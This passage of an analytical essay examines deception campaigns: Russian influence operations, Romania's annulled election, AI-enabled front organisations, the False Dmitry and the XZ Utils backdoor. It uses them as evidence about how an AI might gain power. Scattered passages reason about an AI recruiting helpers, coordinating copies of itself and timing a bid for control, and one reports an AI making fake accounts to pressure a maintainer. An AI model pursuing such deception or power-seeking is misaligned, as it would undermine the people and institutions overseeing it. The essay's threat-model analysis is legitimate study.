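The best-known of these campaigns took place during the 2016 US presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. Researchers and US investigators generally agree that it wanted to help Donald Trump, either by winning voters over to him or by persuading disappointed left-wingers to stay at home or vote for a minor candidate. According to US government reports, it also wanted to weaken American democracy by driving voters further apart.

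Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's material over two years. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 32 million Americans could have seen it on Twitter in the eight months before the election. The Twitter figure includes anyone who had even one Russian post in their feed, whether or not they scrolled past it.

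### Matching Twitter feeds to votes

To find out whether the posts changed anyone's mind, Eady and colleagues combined a survey with records from Twitter. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,496 American Twitter users three times between April and late October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected about 1.2 billion posts that had been written or shared by the accounts these users followed. Twitter later published the accounts it had traced to foreign governments, so the researchers could count the Russian posts in each participant's feed. They then checked whether people who received more of them had moved further towards Trump since April. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as education.

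One per cent of the participants received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the agency mostly reached people who already favoured its candidate. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant received about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

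The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, or in how far apart they thought the candidates were. They also found no meaningful link between exposure and how people voted. Their best estimate was that Russian posts had lowered Trump's support among the participants by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even the top of that range comes to roughly 0.16 points across the whole electorate, which is less than Trump's 0.23-point margin in Michigan, the closest state he won.

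The study was observational. The agency presumably chose its targets, and participants chose whom to follow, so finding no link does not prove that the posts had no effect. The researchers also could not tell which posts people had read. The study covers one platform and leaves out pictures, videos and the hacking of political opponents. The researchers suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust their elections.

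Averages are also little help in judging how the posts affected the people who received the most of them. One per cent of 1,496 is 15 people, and by the study's figures each of them received roughly 30,000 Russian posts. If two or three of them had become committed activists, the averages would hardly have changed. That gap is minor for research on elections, but it matters more when judging whether mass outreach could find a few useful helpers.

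### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the strongest case for a large effect. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first among 13 candidates with nearly 23% of the vote. He had been a huge outsider and had declared no campaign spending, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Romania’s top court annuls presidential vote won by far-right candidate* (2024).

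On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence files alleging that Russia had organised thousands of social media accounts to promote Georgescu. According to *Why Romania’s election was annulled and what happens next*, one file described 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active two weeks before the first round. Nearly 800 of them had been created in 2016. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round. Almost 48,000 Romanians abroad had already voted in the run-off.

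The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun in May 2025. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won it against George Simion, another far-right politician.

Green European Journal's *The unfinished story of Romania’s annulled election* summarises the prosecutor general's September 2025 report on the online campaign. The prosecutors described a Russian-linked operation in which several companies built a network of fake social media pages, AI-generated content and copies of trusted news sites. More than 2,000 Facebook pages, along with accounts on other platforms, allegedly attracted people open to anti-government messages. The network switched to supporting Georgescu closer to polling day. If the prosecutors are right, the operators planned further ahead than bulk fraudsters do, because they gathered an audience before they had a candidate to promote.

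Romanians still disagree about Russia's role in the annulled election. According to Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, the court referred to opaque uses of digital technology and AI and to interference by "state actors", and other Romanian authorities named Russia. Dan has said that Georgescu "without a doubt" benefited from infrastructure Russia had created, but he has not published the detailed report he promised.

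On 27 November 2026, Dan said that the court had annulled the election because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”* (Popescu, 2026), published the same day, reported his clarification that the ruling did not rest directly on Russian interference, but that this did not mean that nobody had attempted it. The two statements are compatible, since hidden spending can break electoral law whoever provides the money.

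Simion's party, the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), calls the annulment a coup. In November 2026 it accused the court, the secret services and the European Commission in a report of more than 400 pages (Rachieru, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*, 2026). AUR has an interest in this account because the story of a stolen election wins it votes. The court's president defended the ruling in April 2026 and said she had never directly felt political pressure (Romania Insider, *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections*, 2026).

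### How many votes did the campaign move?

Georgescu received a little over 2 million of the about 9.4 million votes cast in the first round. Neither the court nor the prosecutors showed how many of these he owed to the online campaign, which is one reason critics objected to the ruling. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, holds that a court should annul an election only if irregularities affected the result, and that this effect is especially hard to show when the irregularities concern online campaigning.

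Many voters had reasons of their own to choose Georgescu. Political scientists and other analysts who spoke to Green European Journal pointed to inequality and anger at the established parties. The runner-up, Elena Lasconi, also campaigned against a corrupt political class. In a January 2026 poll, 36% of Romanians said they trusted Georgescu, the highest share for any politician, although the prosecutors' findings had been public for months. But his popularity in 2026 is weak evidence about the 2024 vote, because the annulment made him famous and gave his supporters a grievance.

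There are also good reasons to suspect a sizeable effect. Georgescu was little known and supposedly spent nothing, yet he beat candidates backed by party organisations. The burst of activity on TikTok came shortly before the vote, when many people were presumably still choosing.

The Romanian campaign may have worked without changing anyone's political opinions. Voters fed up with every established party only have to learn that a suitable outsider exists and has a chance. They can learn this from thousands of videos without knowing who paid for them. In the United States, nearly everyone already knew of Trump and Hillary Clinton and had an opinion of them. The Romanian campaign could therefore have had a substantial effect even though the one on American Twitter did not, and deceivers who use mass outreach will probably do best where people have not yet made up their minds.

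Romania's election is a poor guide to how often such campaigns succeed, though, because Georgescu's surprising result made it famous. Russia reportedly also tried to influence the 2025 presidential elections in Poland and Croatia, and neither country annulled its vote.

### Fake researchers and fake journalists

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, regularly bans accounts it links to covert influence campaigns. It rates each campaign's reach from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. In 2026 it exposed three that scored higher, two of them in its 8 October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

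| Campaign | False front | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, exposed in August | An "expert community" called the International Burke Institute | Few views for most posts, and Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Russian, exposed in October | A research centre in Latin America | News stories, fact-checks and official denials in several countries | 5 |
| Iranian, exposed in October | Seven invented journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets | 4 |

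The Burke Institute's website listed famous scholars as its experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked on the site were copies of other people's work. Despite this elaborate setup, the site attracted only a small audience.

The campaign in Latin America went further. Its operators ran the Social Research Center through an invented woman called Mia Clark and hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators also spread fake audio clips. In one clip, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia, an employee of the state water company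 seemed to say the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it.

The centre also shows a drawback of hiding a campaign's purpose from its recruits. Most of the campaign's messages attacked Ukraine, but the centre described itself as a platform for research on Indians living in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what it published seems to have been its employees' own honest research.

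The widest-reaching story came from Peru. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

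The Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write to editors. One outlet that published its work had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. OpenAI found more generally that stories planted in established outlets reached more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. Unlike a new account, an established outlet already has readers who trust it.

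These ratings measure how far a story travelled, not how many people believed it. A government may, for example, deny a rumour that few people took seriously. So OpenAI's findings show that a front organisation can overcome some of the competition for attention, but they don't show what it gains by doing so.

### Narrow aims and crowded feeds

A narrow aim can explain why deceivers stop after a small success, but it explains much less well why they fail to achieve the small success they wanted. The Internet Research Agency tried to change votes, and as far as Eady and colleagues could tell, its Twitter accounts changed hardly any. A sponsor who wanted to rule the United States and used the same posts would have faced the same competition from the news and reached the same loyal Republicans.

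A more ambitious sponsor could have had the agency write more, but writing alone could not have closed the gap with American politicians and national news organisations, which together put about 35 times as many posts into the average feed. Most of the agency's posts reached people only because someone they followed had shared them. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, said in Michigan Public (2024) that distribution was the main obstacle and that AI-generated content did not remove it. AI makes text easier to produce for everyone, including the deceiver's competitors, but doesn't give people more time to read it.

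Settled opinions should limit a wider aim at least as much as a narrow one, since it is presumably harder to persuade people to accept a new ruler than to stay at home on election day. The exception is an agent that wants helpers rather than a majority. It would benefit from reaching a small group of sympathisers repeatedly, which is roughly what the agency did, and Guo Wengui showed how much a few thousand believers can do. The 2016 study measured opinions and votes, so it doesn't show whether anyone in that group would have done more than vote. It also tested posts, whereas in experiments on AI political persuasion a system could converse with each voter and answer their doubts.

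A state may have a political goal, but its operators also want to keep their jobs. The Russians in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and in some they took credit for events they had not caused. Elkus described the same problem among the informants who misled Putin about Ukraine. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a commercial contractor. These campaigns' modest results may therefore be partly due to employees who cared more about seeming successful than about the goal. An AI that used copies of itself might avoid this if the copies shared its goals and reported honestly.

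If Russia was behind the campaign in Romania, its aim was broad. The country belongs to the European Union and NATO, its president commands the armed forces, and Georgescu was one round away from the office. The Constitutional Court stopped him after crowded feeds and settled opinions had not, which is an example of incumbents using power they already held.

The court's intervention had a downside. In a poll soon afterwards, 62% of Romanians called the annulment a bad decision, and by January 2026 AUR led the other parties with about 38%. A sponsor who wanted a divided Romania may have gained more from the annulment than from the first round, but one who wanted to control the country gained much less. Even if Georgescu had become president, he would have commanded the armed forces but not the ministries, which answer to a government that depends on parliament. His promoters would also have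 needed him to do what they asked.

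## The False Dmitry: an impostor who took the Russian throne

Unlike whoever promoted Georgescu, the man known as the False Dmitry wanted office for himself, and in June 1605 he became tsar of Russia. He was a pretender, a person who claims a royal identity, usually falsely. His deception aimed at power from the start, so a desire for money alone can't explain its limits.

### From Poland to the Kremlin

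The real Prince Dmitry was the youngest son of Ivan the Terrible. He died in 1591, aged eight, supposedly after accidentally cutting his own throat. Ivan's dynasty ended in 1598, when Dmitry's half-brother, Tsar Fyodor, died without an heir. Fyodor's brother-in-law, Boris Godunov, took the throne, and many Russians believed he had ordered Dmitry's murder to clear the way.

In 1603 a young man in Poland-Lithuania announced that he was Dmitry and had escaped the assassins. Dunning writes in *Dmitry, False* that Polish lords helped him raise an army for their own purposes. He secretly became a Catholic and promised Russian territory to one of these lords, Jerzy Mniszech. The Polish king, who did not want a full-scale war, refused to send troops but let his noblemen join the expedition, according to Russian Life's *False Dmitry* (2014). In October 1604 the pretender crossed the border with a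 small, mostly Polish force.

The towns of Chernigov and Putivl soon accepted him as their ruler, and many people in the south joined him. Novgorod-Seversky held out under an officer, Pyotr Basmanov. The tsar's larger army badly defeated the invaders early in the campaign but did not destroy their force. Boris died suddenly in April 1605. His son inherited the throne and lost it within two months, as commanders and nobles went over to the pretender. Basmanov was among them and became the pretender's closest ally.

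The new tsar reigned for 11 months. In May 1606 he married Mniszech's daughter Marina in Moscow. During the festivities, conspirators led by Prince Vasily Shuisky started a riot by telling people that the Polish guests were trying to murder the tsar. Meanwhile about 200 men entered the Kremlin and killed him. Shuisky took the throne, but rumours spread that Dmitry had escaped again, and Russians fought a civil war in his name for years.

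### Who was he?

Boris's government said that the pretender was a runaway monk called Grigory Otrepev, and most historians have agreed. Perrie (2018), in *Recent Western Historiography of the Time of Troubles in Russia*, compares the main views and also agrees. Philip Barbour, an earlier biographer, revived the theory that relatives had rescued the real prince and that he had grown up in the Otrepev family as Grigory. Perrie re-examined key testimony behind this theory and found the theory even less likely than before. Dunning doubts that the pretender was Otrepev and suggests that he might have been the real prince.

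Historians also disagree about whether he believed his own claim. Barbour thought he did, and Dunning argues the same in *Who Was Tsar Dmitrii?*. As tsar he behaved with great confidence and pardoned people who had called him an impostor, but this is weak evidence because a good liar would show confidence too. Shuisky ordered the reign's documents destroyed, except those that supported his own case, so historians must rely heavily on accounts by the tsar's enemies and by foreigners.

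A pretender could sincerely believe his own claim. Uspenskij explains in *Tsar and Pretender* that Russians thought God chose the true tsar, but they had no agreed way to recognise him. Many expected a tsar to have special marks on his body, such as a cross or an eagle, so a man with an unusual birthmark could persuade himself as well as others that he was the tsar.

If the pretender was the real prince, he deceived no one about his birth, and no impostor became tsar of Russia. If he was mistaken but sincere, his followers still acted on a false belief, but he was not the one who lied to them.

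### What the claim did

The claim to be Ivan's son gave an unknown man in his early twenties a right to be obeyed, which he could not have won by fighting. People who opened a town's gates to him could think of themselves as loyal subjects rather than traitors helping a foreign-backed adventurer. Perrie finds that he won support from every part of society by claiming to be the true tsar. Russia already had several crises in 1604, including the effects of a famine, but Dunning concludes that civil war began only when the pretender appeared and invaded.

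The pretender's success also depended on other conditions. His claim was so attractive because Boris's own right to rule was doubtful. Uspenskij notes that the most striking pretenders appeared when the hereditary succession had broken down and the person on the throne could look like a pretender too. The invasion also needed troops, and these were Polish noblemen and Cossacks, the armed frontiersmen of the south. Even with the claim and these troops, the pretender spent six months in the border provinces. He had no part in Boris's death, and he reached Moscow about two months after it.

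Later impostors told the same story in other circumstances, so they offer a rough test of whether the lie was enough to win the throne. A second False Dmitry appeared in 1607 and claimed to have survived the Kremlin murder as well. Marina "recognised" him as her husband, and he camped with an army at Tushino, just outside Moscow, but he never took the capital and died in 1610. A third lasted from 1611 to 1612. So the lie was not enough, even with an army behind it. Shuisky became tsar without impersonating anyone, but he came from one of the grandest families in Russia and already had access to the court. The lie gave an outsider a substitute for that position.

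### Why nobles could use a claim they doubted

For a noble thinking of deserting the Godunovs, whether the pretender would win mattered more than whether he was really Dmitry. If the noble expected to gain land worth 1,000 roubles by joining a pretender who won, and to lose property worth 3,000 by joining one who lost, joining would be worthwhile once the chance of victory exceeded 75%. That chance depended on how many other people accepted the pretender's claim, or acted as if they did, because each defection made victory more likely. Whether the claim was true made no difference to the calculation. When Boris died and left a young heir, every noble's estimate of the pretender's chances must have risen sharply at the same time.

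The claim probably also helped the great families agree on a candidate. Shuisky had hoped to become tsar after Boris's death, but rival nobles had little reason to promote him over themselves. They could all accept a son of Ivan without conceding that another family was better than their own.

The pretender rewarded people who accepted him. *Правление царя Дмитрия (1605-1606)*, Dunning's article on the reign, describes how the pretender negotiated with the boyars, the highest-ranking nobles, before he entered Moscow. They discussed who would get which offices, whether the boyars could keep their estates and how to remove the Godunovs from the council. Only Boris's close relatives lost their positions and property. Families whom Boris had exiled or impoverished, such as the Romanovs, got their rank and lands back. The dead prince's mother, who had become a nun, acknowledged the new tsar as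 her son. She regained her place in the Kremlin, and three of her brothers and two cousins received high positions on the council. She would have had a strong motive to recognise him even if she had never seen him before.

The Russian historian Ruslan Skrynnikov went further, arguing that the boyars had known all along that the tsar was an impostor, controlled him, and got rid of him when he was no longer useful. Dunning replies that the tsar had many allies on the council and usually got his way, and that only a small group plotted against him. The way the tsar was killed supports Dunning on the last point. The conspirators brought people onto the streets by saying that the tsar was in danger, and they would have had little reason to say this if most of Moscow had wanted him dead.

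Even if Dunning is right, a title that rests on a disputed identity gives other people leverage over its holder. The nobles could not easily deny that Ivan's acknowledged heir was tsar, but they could always revive the claim that this man was Otrepev. Immediately after killing him, Shuisky's men dragged his body to Red Square and denounced him as an impostor.

### How he lost the throne

Shuisky had first plotted against the tsar within days of his arrival in Moscow. The tsar put him on public trial and acted as prosecutor. He spoke so well that the boyars called for Shuisky's execution, but at the last minute he changed the sentence to exile. A few months later he let Shuisky return to the council. Historians don't know why. Skrynnikov thought the boyars forced him to be lenient, while Dunning thinks he may have wanted to appear merciful.

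*The reign of tsar Dmitry (1605-1606)*, the second part of Dunning's article, follows the plot after Shuisky's return. Three men tried to kill the tsar in January 1606 and died without naming their accomplices. The tsar then hired several hundred foreign bodyguards. In March, after he spoke to the Moscow musketeers, they tore to pieces seven of their comrades who had joined the conspiracy. The remaining plotters chose the wedding for their attack because the tsar was about to leave on a campaign against the Crimean Tatars and would be harder to reach among his soldiers.

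His marriage had also lost him support. Marriage into the tsar's family was one of the few ways for a noble family to rise, and he had passed over all of their daughters for a foreigner. Marina insisted on remaining a Catholic, which offended strict Orthodox churchmen. He owed his start to her family, so he could hardly have pleased both his Polish backers and the Russians who resented them. People who rise by making promises to groups that want different things often have this problem. Some high-born princes had also hoped to dominate the new government, and were disappointed when he preferred Basmanov and other men of lower rank.

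Better precautions might have saved him. He ignored warnings about Shuisky and rumours of plots, and walked around Moscow with one or two guards. A more suspicious ruler with the same claim could have lasted much longer, but he would still have needed the nobles, who commanded his armies and governed his towns.

### One throne and 147 pretenders

The first False Dmitry was one of many pretenders in Russia, but the only one to become tsar. History Today's *Russian Pretenders of the Early 17th Century* suggests that earlier pretenders in Moldavia and Portugal were probably models for the Russian ones. After 1605, hardly a reign passed in Russia without a pretender until almost the end of the eighteenth century. *Самозванство в Україні XVII–XVIII ст* (Бовгиря, 2015), an article on pretenders in Ukraine, cites the historian Oleg Usenko's count of at least 147 in Russia in the seventeenth and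 eighteenth centuries.

The success rate depends heavily on which people one includes:

| Group | Number of pretenders | Share who became tsar |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth and eighteenth centuries | At least 147 | At most 0.7% |
| Early seventeenth century only | More than a dozen | At most about 8% |
| Those in the early seventeenth century who claimed to be Prince Dmitry himself | At least 3 | At most a third |

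The figure in the second row comes from Perrie's *Pretenders and Popular Monarchism in Early Modern Russia* (2002). Even this group includes people who did not try to become tsar. Perrie points out that several Cossack "princes" of the period claimed only to be relatives of Tsar Dmitry and acted in his name.

The larger count has the same problem. *Самозванство как объект социально-политологического анализа* (Арканникова, 2009) defines a pretender broadly enough to include someone who merely called himself the tsar's brother or the empress's fiancé. Many pretenders had no followers. Others were swindlers, or were used by people with their own plans. Бовгиря adds that the authorities in eighteenth-century Ukraine treated careless remarks as serious political crimes, which may have put some harmless people on record as pretenders. If only 50 of the 147 made a serious attempt, the success rate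 would be 2%.

The attempts also varied widely. In 1738 a former monk called Ivan Mynytsky, who said that Christ had told him in a dream that he would rule, gathered more than 50 supporters in a Ukrainian village. Almost a thousand people were preparing to swear loyalty to him when the authorities arrested him, and they later had him broken on the wheel. In 1673 a man who claimed to be the tsar's son Simeon reached the Zaporozhian Cossacks, whose leader protected him for about a year. The leader handed him over after the government threatened to cut off trade and held some of the leader's envoys hostage, just as the protectors of the scam compounds gave up their guests when sheltering them became too damaging.

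One success is also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if all 147 pretenders had made independent attempts with the same chance of success, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 3.7%. The attempts were not independent, because later pretenders copied the first one's method of combining Cossack troops with a foreign patron, and rulers had learned to watch for it. The count also covers only Russia, so it leaves out Ivan Pidkova, a Zaporozhian Cossack who, according to Бовгиря, became ruler of Moldavia in the sixteenth century by posing as the brother of a popular prince.

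### Aim, failure and the two sides

People who reject the comparison with scams can point out that no fraudster who was after money took a state this way. A copycat in 1606 told much the same kind of lie as Dmitry and had far more followers than most fraudsters, but he pursued a different goal. Cossacks on the Volga invented a "Tsarevich Petr", supposedly Dmitry's nephew, and up to 4,000 of them robbed merchants under his name. Dmitry wrote that Petr would be welcome in Moscow if he was genuine and should leave the country if he was not, but Petr kept away. According to Dunning, he wanted plunder and had no plan to take the capital. After Dmitry's murder, however, he joined the revolt against Shuisky, so his aim may have grown with his opportunities.

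Defenders of the comparison can reply that nearly everyone who aimed at the throne failed, and that most of them were tortured and publicly executed. Even the one who succeeded did not gain decisive power. He had the full authority of a tsar, but a few rivals overthrew and killed him within a year. Such a reaction by incumbents is one of the generic bottlenecks.

The failures are weaker evidence than they look, though. The Russian record contains 146 failures and one success, the False Dmitry. If each attempt had a one in 147 chance of success, 146 attempts would all fail about 37% of the time, and most people would then conclude that an impostor could not become tsar. At those odds, it would take about 440 serious attempts to bring the chance of seeing no success down to 5%, and scammers have probably made far fewer.

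The rate is weak evidence of how an AI would do, because it averages over visionaries, runaway soldiers and bandits, most of whom had no army and chose their moment badly. An AI might choose its moment better, but few modern states would hand power to a lost prince, and an AI could not pose as one. It would need some other claim that officials and commanders would accept, and they would judge it partly by what they stood to gain.

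## The XZ Utils backdoor: years of patience aimed at a few people

The False Dmitry had to win over towns, army commanders and nobles before he could enter Moscow. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan gained control of a small computer program by winning the trust of one tired volunteer. Jia Tan then hid a backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers, in the program and came within weeks of having access to a large share of the world's servers.

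### One volunteer and very many servers

XZ Utils is open-source software for compressing files, so anyone may read, copy and use its code for free. Lasse Collin, who has maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby, decides which changes to accept and publishes new versions. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) report around ten active members in the project's chat channel.

Programmers rarely write code that somebody else gives away. Schneier (2024) explains in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* that they build their programs out of ready-made pieces called libraries, so an obscure library can end up almost everywhere. He estimates that XZ Utils is on hundreds of millions of computers. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu use it. Debian and Ubuntu are distributions, versions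 of the free operating system Linux whose developers collect thousands of programs and send out updates to them.

XZ Utils was especially valuable to an intruder because of its link to OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not itself need XZ Utils, but several distributions had modified it in a way that also loaded part of XZ Utils. Whoever controlled Collin's hobby project could therefore tamper with logins on servers running those distributions.

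### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Jia Tan first sent a small improvement to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. Russ Cox, a programmer who reconstructed the events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), considers the early contributions harmless even in hindsight. Jia Tan eventually wrote more than 500 changes for several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

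In April 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, and an account called Dennis Ens joined in a month later. Cox lists seven emails from the two accounts over two months. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ Utils was only a hobby. Ens expressed sympathy, told him that "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand over part of the work.

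On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. Cox thinks the pressure worked, and it probably helped. But Collin had already told Ens on 19 May, in his first reply, that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role. Jia Tan's useful work may have persuaded him more than the complaints did.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a new version for the first time. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan spent much of that year on maintenance, including translations. In January 2024 Jia Tan took control of the project's web page.

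Jia Tan published the first version with the backdoor on 24 February 2024, and within days urged a developer of Fedora, another distribution, to include it. In March, an account called Hans Jansen and several other unknown accounts asked Debian to adopt the latest version. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024) distinguishes these accounts from the ones that had pressed Collin two years earlier, although Ens reappeared around this time to urge faster updates.

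### Discovery

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who develops the database PostgreSQL, did not work on XZ Utils. In March 2024 he was measuring tiny differences in speed and had shut down almost everything else on his test machine. He noticed the login program using the processor when the machine should have been idle. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026) retells the popular version of the story, in which he first noticed that logging in took half a second too long. Freund called this a myth in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024). The delay was real, but he used it later to tell whether the backdoor was active.

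He alerted Debian privately on 28 March and the next day published a warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Debian's developers immediately reverted to an older version. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

### Who was behind it

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, and Mastronardi wrote in July 2026 that the operator might remain unidentified. Reuters' *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024) reported that many people who had examined the code suspected a powerful intelligence service, mainly because the work was so skilled. An administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that there was no indication yet whether a state, a hacking group or a lone developer was responsible.

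Little is known about who ran the helper accounts. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, which suggests they were created for this purpose. Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, describes the three identities that pressed Collin in 2022 as Singaporean, Indian and German, but names are easy to invent. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the person who supplied a component the backdoor needed was part of the plot. Cox identifies that person as Hans Jansen, who returned in 2024 to promote the new version, which makes innocence less likely.

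Nobody knows what the operator wanted either, because no one has seen the backdoor in use. It worked only for the holder of a secret key, which would suit a spy, but also a patient criminal who planned to sell access to the servers or extort money from their owners. So the case shows what a deceiver can achieve by working for years towards access without asking anybody for money, but not what one achieves by aiming at power.

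Collin published a clean version on 29 May 2024. On his website, under the name Larhzu (2024), he writes that removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant deleting eight changes. Nearly all of Jia Tan's visible work was apparently genuine. Collin has been writing his own account of how the backdoor got in, but says it is taking much longer than he expected. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found the backdoor in at least 35 old Linux images that were still available to download.

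### How it differed from fraud

| | Bulk email fraud | Scam compounds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approached | 347.6 million addresses in Storm's pharmacy campaign | Many strangers, then long conversations with those who reply | One maintainer, then a few people at distributions |
| Time spent on each | Almost none | Days to months | 29 months, mostly on one person |
| What counts as success | A purchase | The victim's savings | The right to publish new versions |
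| What the person must do | Pay a stranger | Pay a stranger repeatedly | Share unpaid work with a proven helper |

Collin accepted help from someone who really was helping, so he did not have to believe a strange story or do anything he thought was wrong. The developers at the distributions only had to accept a routine update, and nobody had to persuade the server owners of anything. Mass outreach fails mostly because nearly everyone ignores strangers, but here one person's agreement could affect millions of machines.

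Scarce attention had limited the Russian posts on Twitter, but here it helped the deceiver. Collin had more work than he could handle and hardly anyone to share it with, so he welcomed a competent volunteer.

The operator also did not depend on anyone like a money mule. Jia Tan needed a trusted position and earned one instead of recruiting somebody who already had it. Collin could not betray the plan because he did not know about it. If one person ran all the fake accounts, nobody else had to keep the secret.

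Herley's threshold for pursuing a target, the cost divided by the prize, explains why fraudsters rarely work this way. Suppose the operation took five person-years of skilled labour at $150,000 a year, or $750,000. A fraudster who hoped to get $70,000 from Collin would lose money even if success were certain. If access to the servers was worth $100 million to the operator, the attempt made sense at any chance of success above 0.75%. A criminal could have sought the same access for profit, but would have had to pay for years of work before earning anything. The attacker's time horizon and capital therefore matter here at least as much as its final aim.

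A forecaster who knew only the record of mass scams would have missed all this. The response rate to bulk email does not show how one person will respond to a deceiver who has chosen him for his position and his exhaustion. The record of espionage would have been a better guide. Schneier recalls that in 2020 Russia planted a backdoor in SolarWinds software that affected 14,000 networks. Freund says that open-source developers had already caught a few other attempts to insert backdoors.

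The effort this kind of attack takes may not protect other projects for long. Przymus and Durieux expect automation to make such attacks simpler, and in a 2026 test an AI system made fake accounts to pressure a maintainer.

### Luck, and what the access was worth

Freund insists he was lucky. One of his automated tests had already failed in late February because of the backdoor. He looked into it, ran out of time and switched off the warning. He is not sure he would have found the cause in March if he had not remembered the earlier failure.

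The discovery was only partly luck. Other developers had been working to reduce the number of libraries that OpenSSH loaded on Linux, as a general precaution, and their change would have cut the backdoor off from OpenSSH. Freund suspects that the operator saw this coming, hurried, and released a backdoor slow enough for him to notice. Developers at Red Hat, the company that sponsors Fedora, had also been seeing errors since early March, but Jia Tan gave them a false explanation and a fake fix. Somebody might eventually have found the backdoor without Freund, but by then it could have been on most of the internet's servers, because the vast majority of them, according to Schneier, run Debian or Red Hat's version of Linux.

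Even that would have given access to machines, not control of the institutions that own them. The holder of the key could have run any command on an affected server, including commands to copy secrets or destroy data. But this would not have made soldiers obey Jia Tan. Officials who discover an intruder can disconnect a server, restore files from backups and give instructions by telephone.

Each use of the backdoor would also have risked exposing it. If that risk were one in a thousand per break-in, the backdoor would probably have been discovered within about 700 break-ins. An operator could have spied on a few chosen targets for years. Attacking everywhere at once could have done enormous damage, but the operator would soon have lost the backdoor.

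One trusted position can, however, lead to another. On 20 March 2024, eight days before Freund raised the alarm, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan beside himself as a maintainer of the XZ code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant harm, but thinks the position would have given Jia Tan useful leverage. An intruder inside many servers could also have installed other backdoors, so removing the original would not have been enough. Such gains build on one another in a way that a thief's takings do not, though they still fall far short of controlling a government.

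### The successes nobody hears about

A successful fraud usually comes to light because the victim misses the money, but a successful backdoor may never be discovered, since the computer's owner loses nothing visible. The known cases of this kind of deception are therefore a biased sample.

Because this backdoor was found by luck, the security expert Bruce Schneier believes that similar operations have succeeded before (*XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier on Security, 2024). His inference is reasonable, but it rests on a single case and nobody can check it directly. Some other spying operations did go unnoticed for a long time. In 2021 Symantec, a security company, found a program called Daxin that spies may have been using for over ten years. *GitHub History Exposes Two Years of Chinese Espionage Orders* (Arghire, 2026) reports on Chinese-speaking spies who controlled their backdoors from public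 pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and targeted victims in 23 countries.

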